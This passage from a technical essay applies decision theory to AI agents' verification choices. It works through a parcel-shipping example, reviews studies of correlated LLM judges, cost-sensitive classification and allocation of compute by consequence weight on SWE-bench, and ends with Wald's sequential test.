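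Grouping can also lower the hit rate, as it did for Qwen3-8B on the mathematics problems, from 38.4% to 30.8%. Yang therefore recommends using a labelled sample to test whether the groups differ, and separating them only if they do. The models are small, and the study counts every error as equally bad, but its warning applies to the shipping agent, whose operator should test calibration separately for, say, domestic and foreign addresses. If the score doesn't help identify which foreign addresses are wrong, but 30% of them are, that rate alone justifies looking up every one at *L* = 100.

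### Putting a number on the loss

Many organisations record severity on an ordinal scale, which ranks failures without measuring how much worse one is than another. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) use such a scale for a system that judges scientific claims. They rank wrongly supporting a claim as worse than wrongly rejecting one, and give abstaining a cost of zero.

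Ranking outcomes by severity doesn't show whether a check is worth doing. A wrong delivery is worse than not shipping, and not shipping is worse than a lookup, whether *L* is 20, 100 or 1,000. But the best decision is to ship unchecked when *L* is 20, look up the address when it is 100 and decline when it is 1,000. Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 doesn't help, because it treats the steps between them as equal without evidence. Assigning zero loss to abstaining is also a problem, because abstaining would then always have the lowest expected loss. Abdaljalil and colleagues avoid this by minimising errors at a required level of coverage.

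An operator can turn ranks into numbers by asking people about trade-offs. One question is how many needless refusals they would accept to prevent one wrong delivery. If they say 12 or 13 and a refusal costs 8, *L* is about 100. Another question is how likely a wrong delivery would have to be before they would rather not ship. An answer of 8% also gives *L* = 8 / 0.08 = 100. If the two questions give different values, the operator has a range for *L*.

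The people who would bear the loss from an error are the ones to ask how serious it would be. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an ordering agent for a coffee brand. In one test conversation, the customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A mistake might cost the brand a refund, but it could put the customer in hospital. The automated judge that scored the conversation had no safety category and filed the case under "brand voice".

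An operator who already has a confidence threshold has in effect chosen how much worse a wrong delivery is than a refusal. Shipping beats declining when *p* is below *d*/*L*, so a team that ships at 90% confidence or above is treating a wrong delivery as ten times as bad as a refusal. With *d* = 8, that means *L* = 80, and a threshold of 99% would mean *L* = 800. These values hold only if the confidence is calibrated. If addresses at the 90% mark are wrong 30% of the time, the team is acting as though *L* were about 27. By the same arithmetic, the physicians in de Rooij and colleagues' tuberculosis review were acting as though a missed case was two to five times as bad as the treatment, while the calculated thresholds imply 33 to 50 times.

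The same kind of reasoning can estimate how much value a check uses up. In Ding and colleagues' model, searching is worthwhile if the chance of a right answer after the search, multiplied by a discount for searching, is at least the chance without it. Suppose a search would make an agent 80% sure, but the agent searches only when it is less than 60% sure. It is then behaving as if a search used up a quarter of the answer's value.

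A precise *L* is often unnecessary. The thresholds already worked out for the running example show how far it can be off before each decision changes:

| Decision | Best choice at *L* = 100 | Changes if *L* is |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to look the address up | Look it up | Below 27 or above 556 |
| What to do after a clean report | Ship | Above 656 |
| What to do after a warning | Decline | Below 16 |
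| What to do if no lookup is available | Decline | Below 80 |

If people's answers put *L* between 50 and 400, the operator can stop refining the estimate as long as the lookup is available. Without the lookup, that range doesn't settle whether to ship or decline. Halving the cost of declining to 4 changes the range for the lookup to 19 to 228, which still includes 100.

Underestimating the loss is a more serious mistake than overestimating it. An agent that uses *L* = 100 when the true value is 10 does an unnecessary lookup and sometimes holds back a parcel, which adds 1.54 to its expected loss. If the true value is 1,000, the agent ships after clean reports when it should decline, which adds 4.44. Overestimating can add at most 2.44 here, while underestimating has no upper limit.

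### Misses and false alarms

Real checks can be much better at passing right actions than at catching wrong ones. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models judging feedback on students' programs recognised over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones. *Veritas* (2026) reports the reverse for automatically generated tests of agents' work. Its own system's tests accepted only 45% of correct solutions but rejected 89% of deliberately damaged ones. If the address lookup had similar error rates, its value would change as follows:

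| Type of lookup | Stale addresses caught | Good addresses flagged | Correct reports | Gross value at *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 90% | 5.56 |
| Lenient, like the judges | 25% | 4% | 88.9% | 0.01 |
| Strict, like the generated tests | 89% | 55% | 49.4% | 2.23 |

The lenient lookup is right almost as often as the original because most addresses are good and it passes nearly all of them. But when it passes an address, the chance of error falls only from 10% to 7.99%, barely below the 8% threshold under which shipping is better than declining. The strict lookup is wrong more often than it is right, but it is still worth its cost of 1 because the chance of error falls to 2.6% when it passes an address, and each needless refusal costs only 8.

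Estimating both rates requires two samples, one of actions known to be right and one of actions known to be wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from cases labeled by people, then uses them to correct the judge's raw results. The original lookup flags 18% of parcels, although only 10% have stale addresses. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the two rates gives the true share, (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10. An operator who knows both rates for a check can therefore estimate *p* from the share of actions it flags.

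The correction fails if the check never flags anything. The gate in Zhang and colleagues' ordering system passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge's notes described a suspected bug in 125, but the gate didn't use those notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. Testing the judge alone would not have revealed this, so operators should measure reliability at the point where the check's result affects what happens.

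The sample of wrong actions should consist of the agent's own mistakes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites a study in which 14 models missed 64.5% of the errors when checking their own work but caught the same errors when they came from elsewhere.

### Checks that share a blind spot

The earlier figure of 0.14% after two clean reports holds only for independent lookups. The first lookup misses 10 of the 100 stale addresses in 1,000 parcels, and an independent second one would miss one of those 10. A second lookup that searches an old copy of the same database may miss most of them. If false alarms remain independent, 729 good addresses pass both lookups, and the results are:

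| Of the 10 missed by the first lookup, the second also misses | Chance of error after two clean reports | Expected loss of shipping at *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.14% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 1.09% | 10.9 |
| 10 | 1.35% | 13.5 |

Declining costs 8, so the agent should not ship if there are eight shared misses. If it assumed independence, it would ship and expect to lose only 1.4. The last row is worse than the 1.22% after a single clean report because the second lookup holds back good parcels and no bad ones.

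Han calculates the effect of correlation in longer chains of checks. Suppose half of all answers are right, each check passes every right answer and 30% of wrong ones, and the correlation between two checks' verdicts on a wrong answer is 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of the surviving answers are right, compared with 99.8% if the checks were independent. Errors that survive the early checks are mostly the kind that such checks miss, so each further check catches a smaller share of those that remain. If some errors escape every check of a given kind, adding more checks of that kind can't reduce the chance of error to zero. For example, if five of the 100 stale addresses are out of date in every available database, the chance of error can't fall below 5/905, or 0.55%. Han also shows that two verdicts on each of a set of known errors are enough to estimate the correlation, though so far only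 on synthetic data.

Panels of real models show the same loss. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences. A panel of *k* judges is equivalent to *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ] independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

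Using different models helps only partly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. A false statement in the task description can cause such errors. *Verification Trap* (2026) shows that when the model writing the tests receives the same false premise as the model writing the program, its tests can support wrong programs. Removing the premise from the tester's instructions reduces the problem.

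A second check should therefore draw on different evidence, even if it is less reliable on its own. Suppose the agent asks the recipient to confirm the address, and the recipient's answer is right only 80% of the time but its errors are independent of the database's. After a clean lookup and a confirmation, the chance of error is about 0.31%. If the agent instead runs a second database search that is right 90% of the time but misses eight of the ten errors the first search missed, the chance of error is 1.09%.

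## Dividing a fixed budget by risk reduced, not accuracy gained

An operator who has estimated *p*, *L* and *r* can work out what one check is worth on one case. Most operators also have to divide limited checking among many cases. Trying to get as many cases right as possible is a natural aim, but it can put the checking in the wrong place because it treats every error as equally bad.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful. A harmful action loses 100 if it goes ahead, and stopping a harmless one loses 1. The operator is choosing a screen, meaning a check that covers every action and stops the ones it flags. These are the results for 1,000 actions:

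| Screen | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 10 | 0 | 99% | 1.0 |
| Catches 90% of harm, flags 10% of harmless actions | 1 | 99 | 90% | 0.2 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 990 | 1% | 0.99 |

The most accurate screen leaves the largest loss. Stopping every action is the right decision only 1% of the time, but even that loses slightly less than stopping none.

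### Decisions that take costs into account

The remedy for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes, is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost, even if another class is more probable (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). In the example above, stopping an action is better when its chance of being harmful exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A classifier built for accuracy would stop the action only when that chance exceeded 50%.

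The right cut-off can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment of *x* dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment loses *x*, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of *x*. Refusing gains $20 if the payment is fraudulent, because it may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 if it is legitimate, because it annoys the customer. The bank should refuse when the chance of fraud exceeds (20 + 0.02*x*) / (40 + 1.02*x*). That threshold is 34% for a payment of $20, 15% for $100 and 3.8% for $1,000. The bank should therefore refuse many large payments that are probably legitimate.

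One way to make a classifier account for the severity of different errors is to change the mix of its training examples so that its usual 50% cut-off falls in the right place. For the screen, that would mean keeping only one in a hundred harmless examples. Elkan argues that this has little effect on two standard learning methods, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He recommends training on the unaltered data, estimating probabilities, and then factoring in the severity of errors. This also lets an operator revise *L* without retraining the classifier.

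Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A set of German loan data comes with a table that charges 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer and nothing for the other two outcomes. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged whoever the applicant is, and lending to a good customer earns 1. The table has in effect added 1 to the cost of every good customer, whatever the bank does. This doesn't affect a comparison of two policies on the same customers, or of three screens on the same actions, as above, but it does distort a comparison between months with different customers.

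Medical researchers combine the two kinds of error in a measure called *net benefit*, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain with a hypothetical test for prostate cancer. Among men with a raised result on a first blood test, 10% have a dangerous cancer. The second test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. (The shipping agent's 90% confidence threshold implied a ratio of ten because not shipping has the same cost whether or not the address is good, whereas here only needless biopsies count as a cost.) The formula is

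net benefit = share of all patients correctly flagged − share wrongly flagged × odds at the threshold.

For this test it gives 0.04 − 0.09 × 1/9 = 0.03, which is as good as finding three cancers per hundred men with no needless biopsies. Biopsying nobody scores 0 by definition, and biopsying everyone also scores 0 at this threshold. Yet the test is right for 85% of men, while assuming that nobody has cancer would be right for 90%.

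| Doctor's threshold | A missed cancer counts as | Use the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 needless biopsies | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 needless biopsies | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 needless biopsies | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

A doctor with a 5% threshold should skip the test and biopsy everyone, for the same reason that the agent declined the highest-stakes parcels without a lookup.

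The calculation can also include the burden of the test. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 50, the test's net benefit at the 10% threshold falls by 1/50, from 0.03 to 0.01.

Ranking options by net benefit always gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss. For the screen that catches 90% of harmful actions, net benefit is 0.009 − 0.099 × 1/100 = 0.00801. Subtracting this from the 1% of actions that are harmful and multiplying by 100 gives the loss of 0.2 per action in the first table.

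### The priority rule

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, apply the same reasoning to a budget shared among tasks. Each task can have a cheap treatment or a more expensive one, such as a stronger model, more attempts or an extra check. The consequence weight *w* is how bad a failure on the task would be, relative to failures on other tasks. The marginal gain Δ is how much the expensive treatment raises the chance of success. The best allocation follows in three steps:

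1. If every task gets the cheap treatment, the expected loss is the sum of *w* × (1 − chance of success) over all the tasks.
2. Upgrading one task lowers that sum by *w* × Δ and leaves the other terms unchanged.
3. If all upgrades cost the same, the budget fixes how many there can be. The best choice is the tasks with the largest positive products, because swapping any of them for a task with a smaller product would avoid less loss.

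When upgrades use different amounts of the budget, they should be ranked by *w* × Δ per unit of budget. If all failures are equally bad, *w* is the same for every task and the rule reduces to ranking by Δ per unit of budget, which maximises the expected number of successes. Maximising accuracy is therefore a special case of minimising risk.

Suppose a software team can afford to upgrade two of these five tasks:

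| Task | *w* | Δ | *w* × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a typing error in a help page | 1 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Fix a date format in a report | 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Repair a discount calculation | 50 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Move customer records to a new database | 200 | 0.03 | 6 |
| Rewrite a payment system that neither model can handle | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The result depends on how the team ranks them:

| Ranking | Extra successes expected | Loss avoided |
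|---|---|---|
| By Δ | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| At random (average) | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| By *w* | 0.03 | 6 |
| By *w* × Δ | 0.11 | 10 |

Ranking by Δ produces more than six times as many extra successes as ranking by the product *w*Δ, but avoids less than a fifth of the loss. It does worse than choosing at random. Ranking by *w* alone wastes an upgrade on the payment system, where more computation doesn't help and the team needs some other safeguard.

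The rule assumes that the system acts on every task, however the upgrade turns out. If the system can also decline to act, the gross value of information replaces *w* × Δ.

### The shadow price of the budget

The *shadow price* of a budget is the loss that one more unit of it would avoid. In the example above, a third upgrade would go to the date format and avoid a loss of 1.5, so the shadow price is 1.5 per upgrade. An operator who knows the shadow price can decide on each task separately, which helps when tasks arrive one at a time and nobody can rank the whole queue. The operator makes an upgrade whenever *w* × Δ exceeds the shadow price multiplied by the units of budget it uses. The operator can estimate the shadow price from last week's tasks and raise the estimate if the budget starts to run out early.

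So far, each lookup has had a fixed price of 1. If the agent instead has a limited number of lookups, with a shadow price of 3 each, it should use one only for parcels where its gross value is above 3. The range of stakes that justifies a lookup then shrinks from 27–556 to about 49–356.

Ranking upgrades by loss avoided per unit of budget can fail when single upgrades use much of the budget. Suppose the budget is 5 units. Upgrading the date format takes 1 unit and avoids a loss of 1.5, the discount calculation takes 4 and avoids 4, and the database move takes 5 and avoids 6. The date format ranks first, at 1.5 per unit. The database move ranks second, at 1.2, but no longer fits once the date format is chosen, so the remaining 4 units go to the discount calculation and the total loss avoided is 5.5. Spending the whole budget on the database move would have avoided 6. This is the knapsack problem,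 in which items of different sizes and values compete for limited space. The shortfall is always less than the loss avoided by the first upgrade that did not fit, so it is negligible for an operator choosing among thousands of small checks. When there are only a few large ones, it is worth comparing the combinations directly.

Valuing checks one at a time also fails when they are useful only together. At *L* = 1,000, one address lookup has no gross value, but two independent lookups have a gross value of 4.84. A program that valued each lookup separately would never run the first, so it needs to treat the pair as a single option with a cost of 2.

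### Dividing repeated attempts

A model can often use several units of computation on one task, for example by attempting it repeatedly and using a test to pick out a successful attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, an extra attempt after the first *b* raises the chance of success by *s*(1 − *s*)^*b*. Successive attempts add 0.8, 0.16 and 0.03 for an easy task with *s* = 0.8, and 0.1, 0.09 and 0.08 for a hard one with *s* = 0.1. Accuracy is highest if the first two attempts go to the easy task and the next goes to the hard one. If failing the hard task is 20 times as bad as failing the easy one, its gains count as 2, 1.8, 1.62 and so on, and the first nine attempts should go to it.

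Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, divide attempts in this way but with equal weights. They train a small predictor on a language model's internal activity to estimate how much each further attempt would help, then repeatedly give the next attempt to the question with the largest predicted gain. This procedure is optimal if each attempt on a question adds less than the one before. On mathematics problems, it needed 25% to 50% fewer attempts than an equal allocation to reach the same success rate when the budget was at least eight attempts per question.

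On programming problems, one version of the method did worse than an equal allocation at large budgets. Half of the problems were ones the model had no chance of solving. When the predictor gave such a problem a 1% chance, the predicted gain from another attempt hardly fell with each failure, so the method kept assigning it attempts. Damani and colleagues avoided this by grouping problems with similar predictions and giving every problem in a group the same number of attempts.

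Consequence weights make such mistakes more harmful. If the software team estimated Δ for the payment system at 0.01 instead of 0, its product would be 5. The payment system would then take the place of the discount calculation, and the loss avoided would fall from 10 to 6.

Other methods reduce the need to predict gains. The method in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2026) generates a few answers to every question, drops each question once an answer scores well enough, and spends the rest of the budget on the remaining questions. On 500 mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by up to 11.1 percentage points for the same budget. The method in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) divides checks among the steps of a single mathematics problem and uses more where the candidate next steps are hard to tell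 apart. It was more accurate than the standard alternatives with 44% fewer checks. Both methods aim only to increase the number of right answers. That makes sense for a set of exam problems, but not for a queue that contains both a help page and a database move, because an error in one can do much more harm than an error in the other.

### A test on software tasks

A study by He and colleagues found only weak signs that models reason more before answering when failure would be worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 20.5% more reasoning on high-consequence software tasks than on low-consequence ones, and o4-mini produced 31.4% more. Qwen3-8B showed no difference, and two other models hit their length limits too often to show a useful pattern. An operator who wants more computation to go to high-consequence tasks therefore has to arrange that from outside the model.

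For their main test, He and colleagues used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark in which AI systems fix reported bugs in real software projects. A language model read each bug report and its correct fix, then sorted the task into one of three classes by the consequence of failure. The 60 low-consequence tasks, such as errors in documentation or layout, had a weight of 0. The 196 medium-consequence tasks, such as a wrong return value that stays contained, had a weight of 1. The 44 high-consequence tasks, which included silent data corruption, security bypasses and irreversible deletion, had a weight of 2.

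The researchers already had results for 16 public systems on every task. They used the four weakest as the cheap treatment and the four strongest as the expensive one. Every policy could upgrade 75 tasks, a quarter of the total:

| How the policy chose tasks to upgrade | Weighted loss | High-consequence tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest first, judged from the 16 systems' results | 268.25 | 6.8% | 5.4% |
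| At random | 231.20 | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Hardest first, predicted from the bug report | 224.00 | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| Highest consequence first, predicted from the bug report | 209.75 | 51.1% | 18.4% |
| Highest consequence first, judged with the fix in view | 205.75 | 58.5% | 18.7% |
| Predicted consequence × Δ, with Δ taken from the results | 186.00 | 50.6% | 27.4% |

Choosing which tasks to upgrade by predicted consequence raised success on high-consequence tasks from 19.4% to 51.1%, while overall accuracy stayed almost the same as with random choice. Consequence was nearly unrelated to Δ (rank correlation 0.09), so an upgrade was about as likely to turn failure into success on a serious task as on a trivial one. Moving upgrades to the serious tasks therefore changed which tasks succeeded but barely changed how many.

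Much of the rise in success on high-consequence tasks follows from the set-up. The strong systems solved 59% of these tasks and the weak ones 7%, so any policy that sends most of them to the strong systems will come close to 59%. The experiment still had to show that a program can identify high-consequence tasks in advance. The predictor, which saw only the bug report and any files it mentioned, rated 39 of the 44 as high and none as low. It also rated 45 medium tasks as high, so some upgrades went to less serious work.

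He et al. report a 21.8% reduction in weighted loss, but the comparison is with the policy in the first row, which is a very weak baseline. All 16 systems failed on 76 of the tasks. The first-row policy upgrades the 75 hardest tasks, so it must have used every upgrade on tasks that no system solved, and its loss is the same as with no upgrades. The reduction is 9.3% compared with choosing tasks at random and 6.4% compared with choosing them by predicted difficulty.

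The size of the benefit also depends on the weights assigned to the three classes, which only rank failures by severity. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the reduction relative to random choice falls to 5.7%, and with 0, 1 and 5 it rises to 18.7%. Choosing by consequence was better than choosing at random under all five sets of weights tested.

The labels are less secure. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produced both the predictions and the reference labels, which may have made them agree more than they should. A DeepSeek model given the same instructions rated 54.7% of the tasks high-consequence, while Qwen rated 14.7%. With DeepSeek's labels as the weights, choosing tasks by predicted consequence reduced the loss by only about 4% relative to random choice. Ranking by consequence can't do much better than random choice if most tasks are labelled high-consequence. On a second set of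 140 database tasks, the reduction was 2.8% with Qwen's labels and disappeared with DeepSeek's.

The software maintainers' behaviour gives some support to Qwen's labels. They had copied the fix into older releases for 8% of the bugs it labelled low-consequence, 21% of the medium ones and 42% of the high ones. Some of this pattern comes from differences between projects, and a comparison within projects was not statistically significant.

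Severity also depends on what the software is used for. He and colleagues asked two models to rate 100 of the tasks, first as part of a hobby project and then as part of a safety-critical industrial system. The quarter of tasks rated most severe in each setting overlapped by 36% for one model and 52% for the other. An operator therefore can't take *w* from a general list of serious bugs, and has to include the software's purpose in the predictor's input.

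### The same test within one model

In the main test, upgrading a task meant using a different system, so the benefit might have come from the stronger systems' abilities rather than from how computation was allocated. He and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 127 tasks with a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, giving some tasks eight attempts and the rest one. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Eight attempts on every task would have solved 37.0% of them, and one attempt on each would have solved 14.2%.

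The weighted loss was 102.00 when the extra attempts went to the hardest tasks, 91.92 when they went to random tasks and 83.00 when they were allocated by predicted consequence. Allocating by predicted consequence reduced the loss by 9.7% relative to random allocation, close to the reduction in the main test. It reduced the loss by 18.6% relative to choosing the hardest tasks, but by 8.7% when a stricter judge decided whether the attempts had succeeded.

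The type of extra computation also mattered. Increasing the model's reasoning from about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) up to 16,000 produced no steady improvement. With that kind of upgrade, Δ would have been close to zero everywhere, so no ranking would have helped.

### Predicting the gain

The best policy in the main test multiplied consequence by Δ. It reduced the weighted loss to 186 and raised overall accuracy to 27.4%, but it could not be used in a live system because it took Δ from results known only afterwards. The test also used the same results to choose tasks and to score the policy, so the policy benefited from luck. When He and colleagues chose tasks using half of the systems and scored them on the other half, the reduction in loss was 6 to 7 percentage points smaller, but still larger than with consequence alone.

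Their attempts to predict Δ from the bug report failed. They asked two language models to estimate the chances that a basic agent and an advanced agent would fix each bug. The estimates correlated with the actual success rates at up to 0.39, but the difference between the estimates for the two agents barely correlated with the actual difference (between −0.07 and 0.05). A statistical model trained on the text of the reports did little better. It identified tasks with any gain no better than chance on SWE-bench Lite, and worse than chance on the database tasks.

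Ranking by *w* alone is a reasonable response to this failure. An upgrade's expected value is *w* times the average Δ among tasks that look the same in advance. If nothing known in advance predicts Δ, that average is the same for every task, so ranking by *w* gives the same order as ranking by expected value. That assumption was false in the software team's example, where Δ fell as *w* rose, and ranking by *w* reduced the loss by only 6 instead of 10. An operator who knows the average gain for each type of task, such as database moves, can multiply *w* by that average without predicting Δ for each task.

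The failure may also be specific to this setting. Damani et al. predicted how much a question would gain from repeated attempts by one model. They correctly placed questions above or below the median gain 84% of the time in mathematics and 74% in programming, using the model's internal activity and thousands of training questions. He et al. instead predicted the difference between two groups of systems from the text of a few hundred bug reports.

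More evidence becomes available once work on a task begins. Among tasks where the first attempt had failed, an automated check of that attempt weakly predicted whether seven more attempts would succeed (AUROC 0.65, where 0.5 is uninformative). Using a small part of the budget on every task before allocating the rest can therefore be better than fixing the whole allocation in advance.

### Where difficulty is the better guide

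Ranking by consequence works best if failures differ widely in seriousness, if the more resource-intensive treatment helps, and if task difficulty doesn't already indicate where it helps. He et al. tested five sets of tasks. The table shows the share of total weight carried by the most serious quarter of tasks, which would be 25% if all failures were equally bad.

| Tasks | Weight in the most serious quarter | Correlation of difficulty with Δ | Benefit of the expensive treatment | Best guide usable in advance |
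|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 42% | −0.78 | Yes | Consequence |
| Database tasks | 39% | −0.38 | Yes | Consequence |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 35% | 0.06 | Modest | None |
| Financial questions (FinQA) | 36% | 0.01 | None | None |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 50% | 0.26 | Large | Difficulty |

On the financial questions, the expensive reasoning model scored 64.2%, slightly below the cheap model's 66.2%, so no method of choosing which questions to send to it could make much difference.

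The mathematics results were the opposite of the software results. The expensive model raised success from 65.3% to 82.3%, with the largest gains on the harder problems. Many of the hardest software bugs were too difficult for every system, but the expensive model could solve hard mathematics problems that the cheap model struggled with. Sending the hardest problems to the expensive model therefore worked well in mathematics.

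Ranking by consequence can still work better than ranking by difficulty on such problems if the stakes differ enough. He and colleagues assigned stakes to the mathematics problems independently of difficulty, then increased the ratio between the highest and lowest stakes. With equal stakes, ranking by consequence left a loss 28.3% higher than ranking by difficulty. The loss was 6.5% higher at a ratio of 10 to 1, but 3.2% lower at 30 to 1 and 20.2% lower at 1,000 to 1.

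A live trial gave a less favourable result. A stream of 150 financial questions and 150 mathematics problems arrived one at a time, each with stakes of $10,000, $1 million or $10 million. Compared with random choice, ranking by difficulty reduced the weighted loss by 32.7% and ranking by consequence by 18.8%. He and colleagues say they expected this, because difficulty predicts the gain on the mathematics problems. But the stakes differed by a factor of 1,000, and at that ratio ranking by consequence did better in their earlier calculation. The consequence policy also used the expensive models for only 19.3% of the tasks, compared with 25.3% for the difficulty policy. One run with unequal spending can't show which policy is better on such a stream. The trial shows that the allocation can run on live tasks, but nobody has yet shown in a live system that ranking by consequence is the best policy.

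### Certifying as many answers as possible

An operator can also spend a checking budget on certification, using an answer only after it has passed every required check. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, study this problem with a strict total budget and checks that use different amounts of it. Each answer has to meet several criteria, such as numerical consistency and sound logic. Each check gives a noisy score on one criterion, and repeating it improves the estimate of the average score. The aim is to certify as many answers as possible while keeping the probability of certifying any answer that fails a criterion below a chosen limit, δ.

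The budget needed to certify an answer depends mainly on its margins, meaning how far its average scores are above the thresholds. For each criterion, the budget is proportional to the amount one check uses, divided by the square of the margin. If a check uses 1 unit, a margin of 0.3 gives 2 / 0.3², or about 22, and a margin of 0.1 gives 200. The total needed is roughly these figures multiplied by the logarithm of 1/δ. To certify as many answers as possible, a program should start with those that need the least budget. The margins aren't known in advance, so the program has to estimate them as it spends. Xue and colleagues prove that, as δ becomes very small, their algorithm certifies as many answers as any equally reliable method could, except when the budget is exactly at the boundary between certifying one number of answers and the next.

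They also tested the algorithm on 100 school mathematics questions answered by Qwen3-8B. The check that used the least compute looked for a readable final answer, the next had the same model solve the question again, and the third had it solve the question five times and take the majority answer. The algorithm certified more correct answers than a version that ignored how much compute each check used. It also certified more than spreading the budget evenly, which certified almost none when the budget was small. But the limit δ applies only to the checks' average scores, so a certified answer can still be wrong if Qwen3-8B makes the same mistake every time it solves the question.

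Counting certified answers favours easy ones, regardless of how they will be used. With a budget of 200 in the units above, the program could certify nine answers that take 22 each or one that takes 200. The operator withholds uncertified answers, so certifying an answer is worth the loss that withholding it would cause. If withholding the difficult answer loses 50 and withholding each easy one loses 1, certifying the difficult answer is worth 50 and certifying all nine easy ones is worth 9.

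The limit δ also counts all wrong certifications equally, although with *d* = 8 the highest acceptable chance of error falls from 8% at *L* = 100 to 0.8% at *L* = 1,000. An operator whose answers differ this much in stakes needs a stricter certification standard for the more dangerous ones. Certifying those answers then takes more verification effort, which the operator must weigh against the loss from withholding them.

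## Deciding when to stop checking a single case

So far the shipping agent has had one lookup per parcel. If it can run more, it has to decide after each report whether to act or check again. Suppose it can run any number of lookups, at a price of 1 each, and their errors are independent. Independence is a generous assumption, since lookups that use the same database repeat its mistakes.

A stale address is nine times as likely as a good one to produce a warning, and a good address is nine times as likely as a stale one to produce a clean report. Each warning therefore multiplies the odds of a stale address by 9, and each clean report divides them by 9. A warning and a clean report cancel out, so the agent only needs to count how far one kind is ahead of the other:

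| Reports so far | Chance of error | Expected loss if the agent stops | Expected loss if it checks again | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more clean report than warnings | 1.2% | 1.22 | 1.47 | Ship |
| Equal numbers, or none yet | 10% | 8 | 3.19 | Check |
| One more warning than clean reports | 50% | 8 | 6.59 | Check |
| Two more warnings than clean reports | 90% | 8 | 8.75 | Decline |

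The figures for checking again include the price of the lookup and assume that the agent makes the best choice after every later report.

After one clean report, a second lookup would lower the expected loss by about 0.75, less than its price, so the agent should ship.

After one warning, the next lookup can't change the decision by itself. A second warning would raise the chance of error to 90%. A clean report would only bring it back to 10%, and shipping at 10% has an expected loss of 10, so the agent would decline either way. But two clean reports in a row would bring the chance of error down to 1.2%, and the agent could then ship. Suppose it runs one more lookup, declines if that gives a warning, and otherwise runs a last one and follows it. The expected loss is

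1 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3.44 = 6.72,

compared with 8 for declining at once. The 3.44 is the expected loss of a parcel with a 10% chance of error and one lookup left. If the agent can continue for as long as that is worthwhile, 6.72 falls to 6.59.

The rule "stop when the next check has no value" therefore stops too early. An agent following it would decline after the first warning and expect to lose 3.44 per parcel, while the best rule brings this down to 3.19. These are the results for a thousand parcels:

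| Rule | Lookups | Good addresses held back | Stale addresses shipped to | Expected loss per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup, then follow it | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 3.44 |
| Always three lookups, then follow the majority | 3,000 | 25 | 3 | 4.26 |
| Up to three lookups, stopping as soon as the majority is certain or one is clean at the start | 1,270 | 17 | 11 | 3.21 |
| As many lookups as are worthwhile | 1,297 | 10 | 11 | 3.19 |

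The best rule uses 297 more lookups than the single-lookup rule and lets one more stale address through, but it releases 80 good parcels that a false alarm would have held back. Running three lookups on every parcel lets the fewest stale addresses through but has the highest total loss, because most of those lookups go to parcels that already have a clean report.

### Wald's sequential test

The best rule for the parcel is an example of Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each report, the investigator divides the probability of all the reports so far if the address is stale by their probability if it is good. If this ratio falls to a lower limit *A*, the investigator accepts that the address is good. If it rises to an upper limit *B*, the investigator concludes that the address is stale. Otherwise, the investigator takes another observation. For the parcel, *A* is 1/9 (one more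 clean report than warnings) and *B* is 81 (two more warnings than clean reports).

Wald set the limits from the error rates that the investigator was willing to accept. If α is the share of good addresses that the test rejects and β is the share of stale addresses that it passes, then

*A* = β / (1 − α) and *B* = (1 − β) / α.

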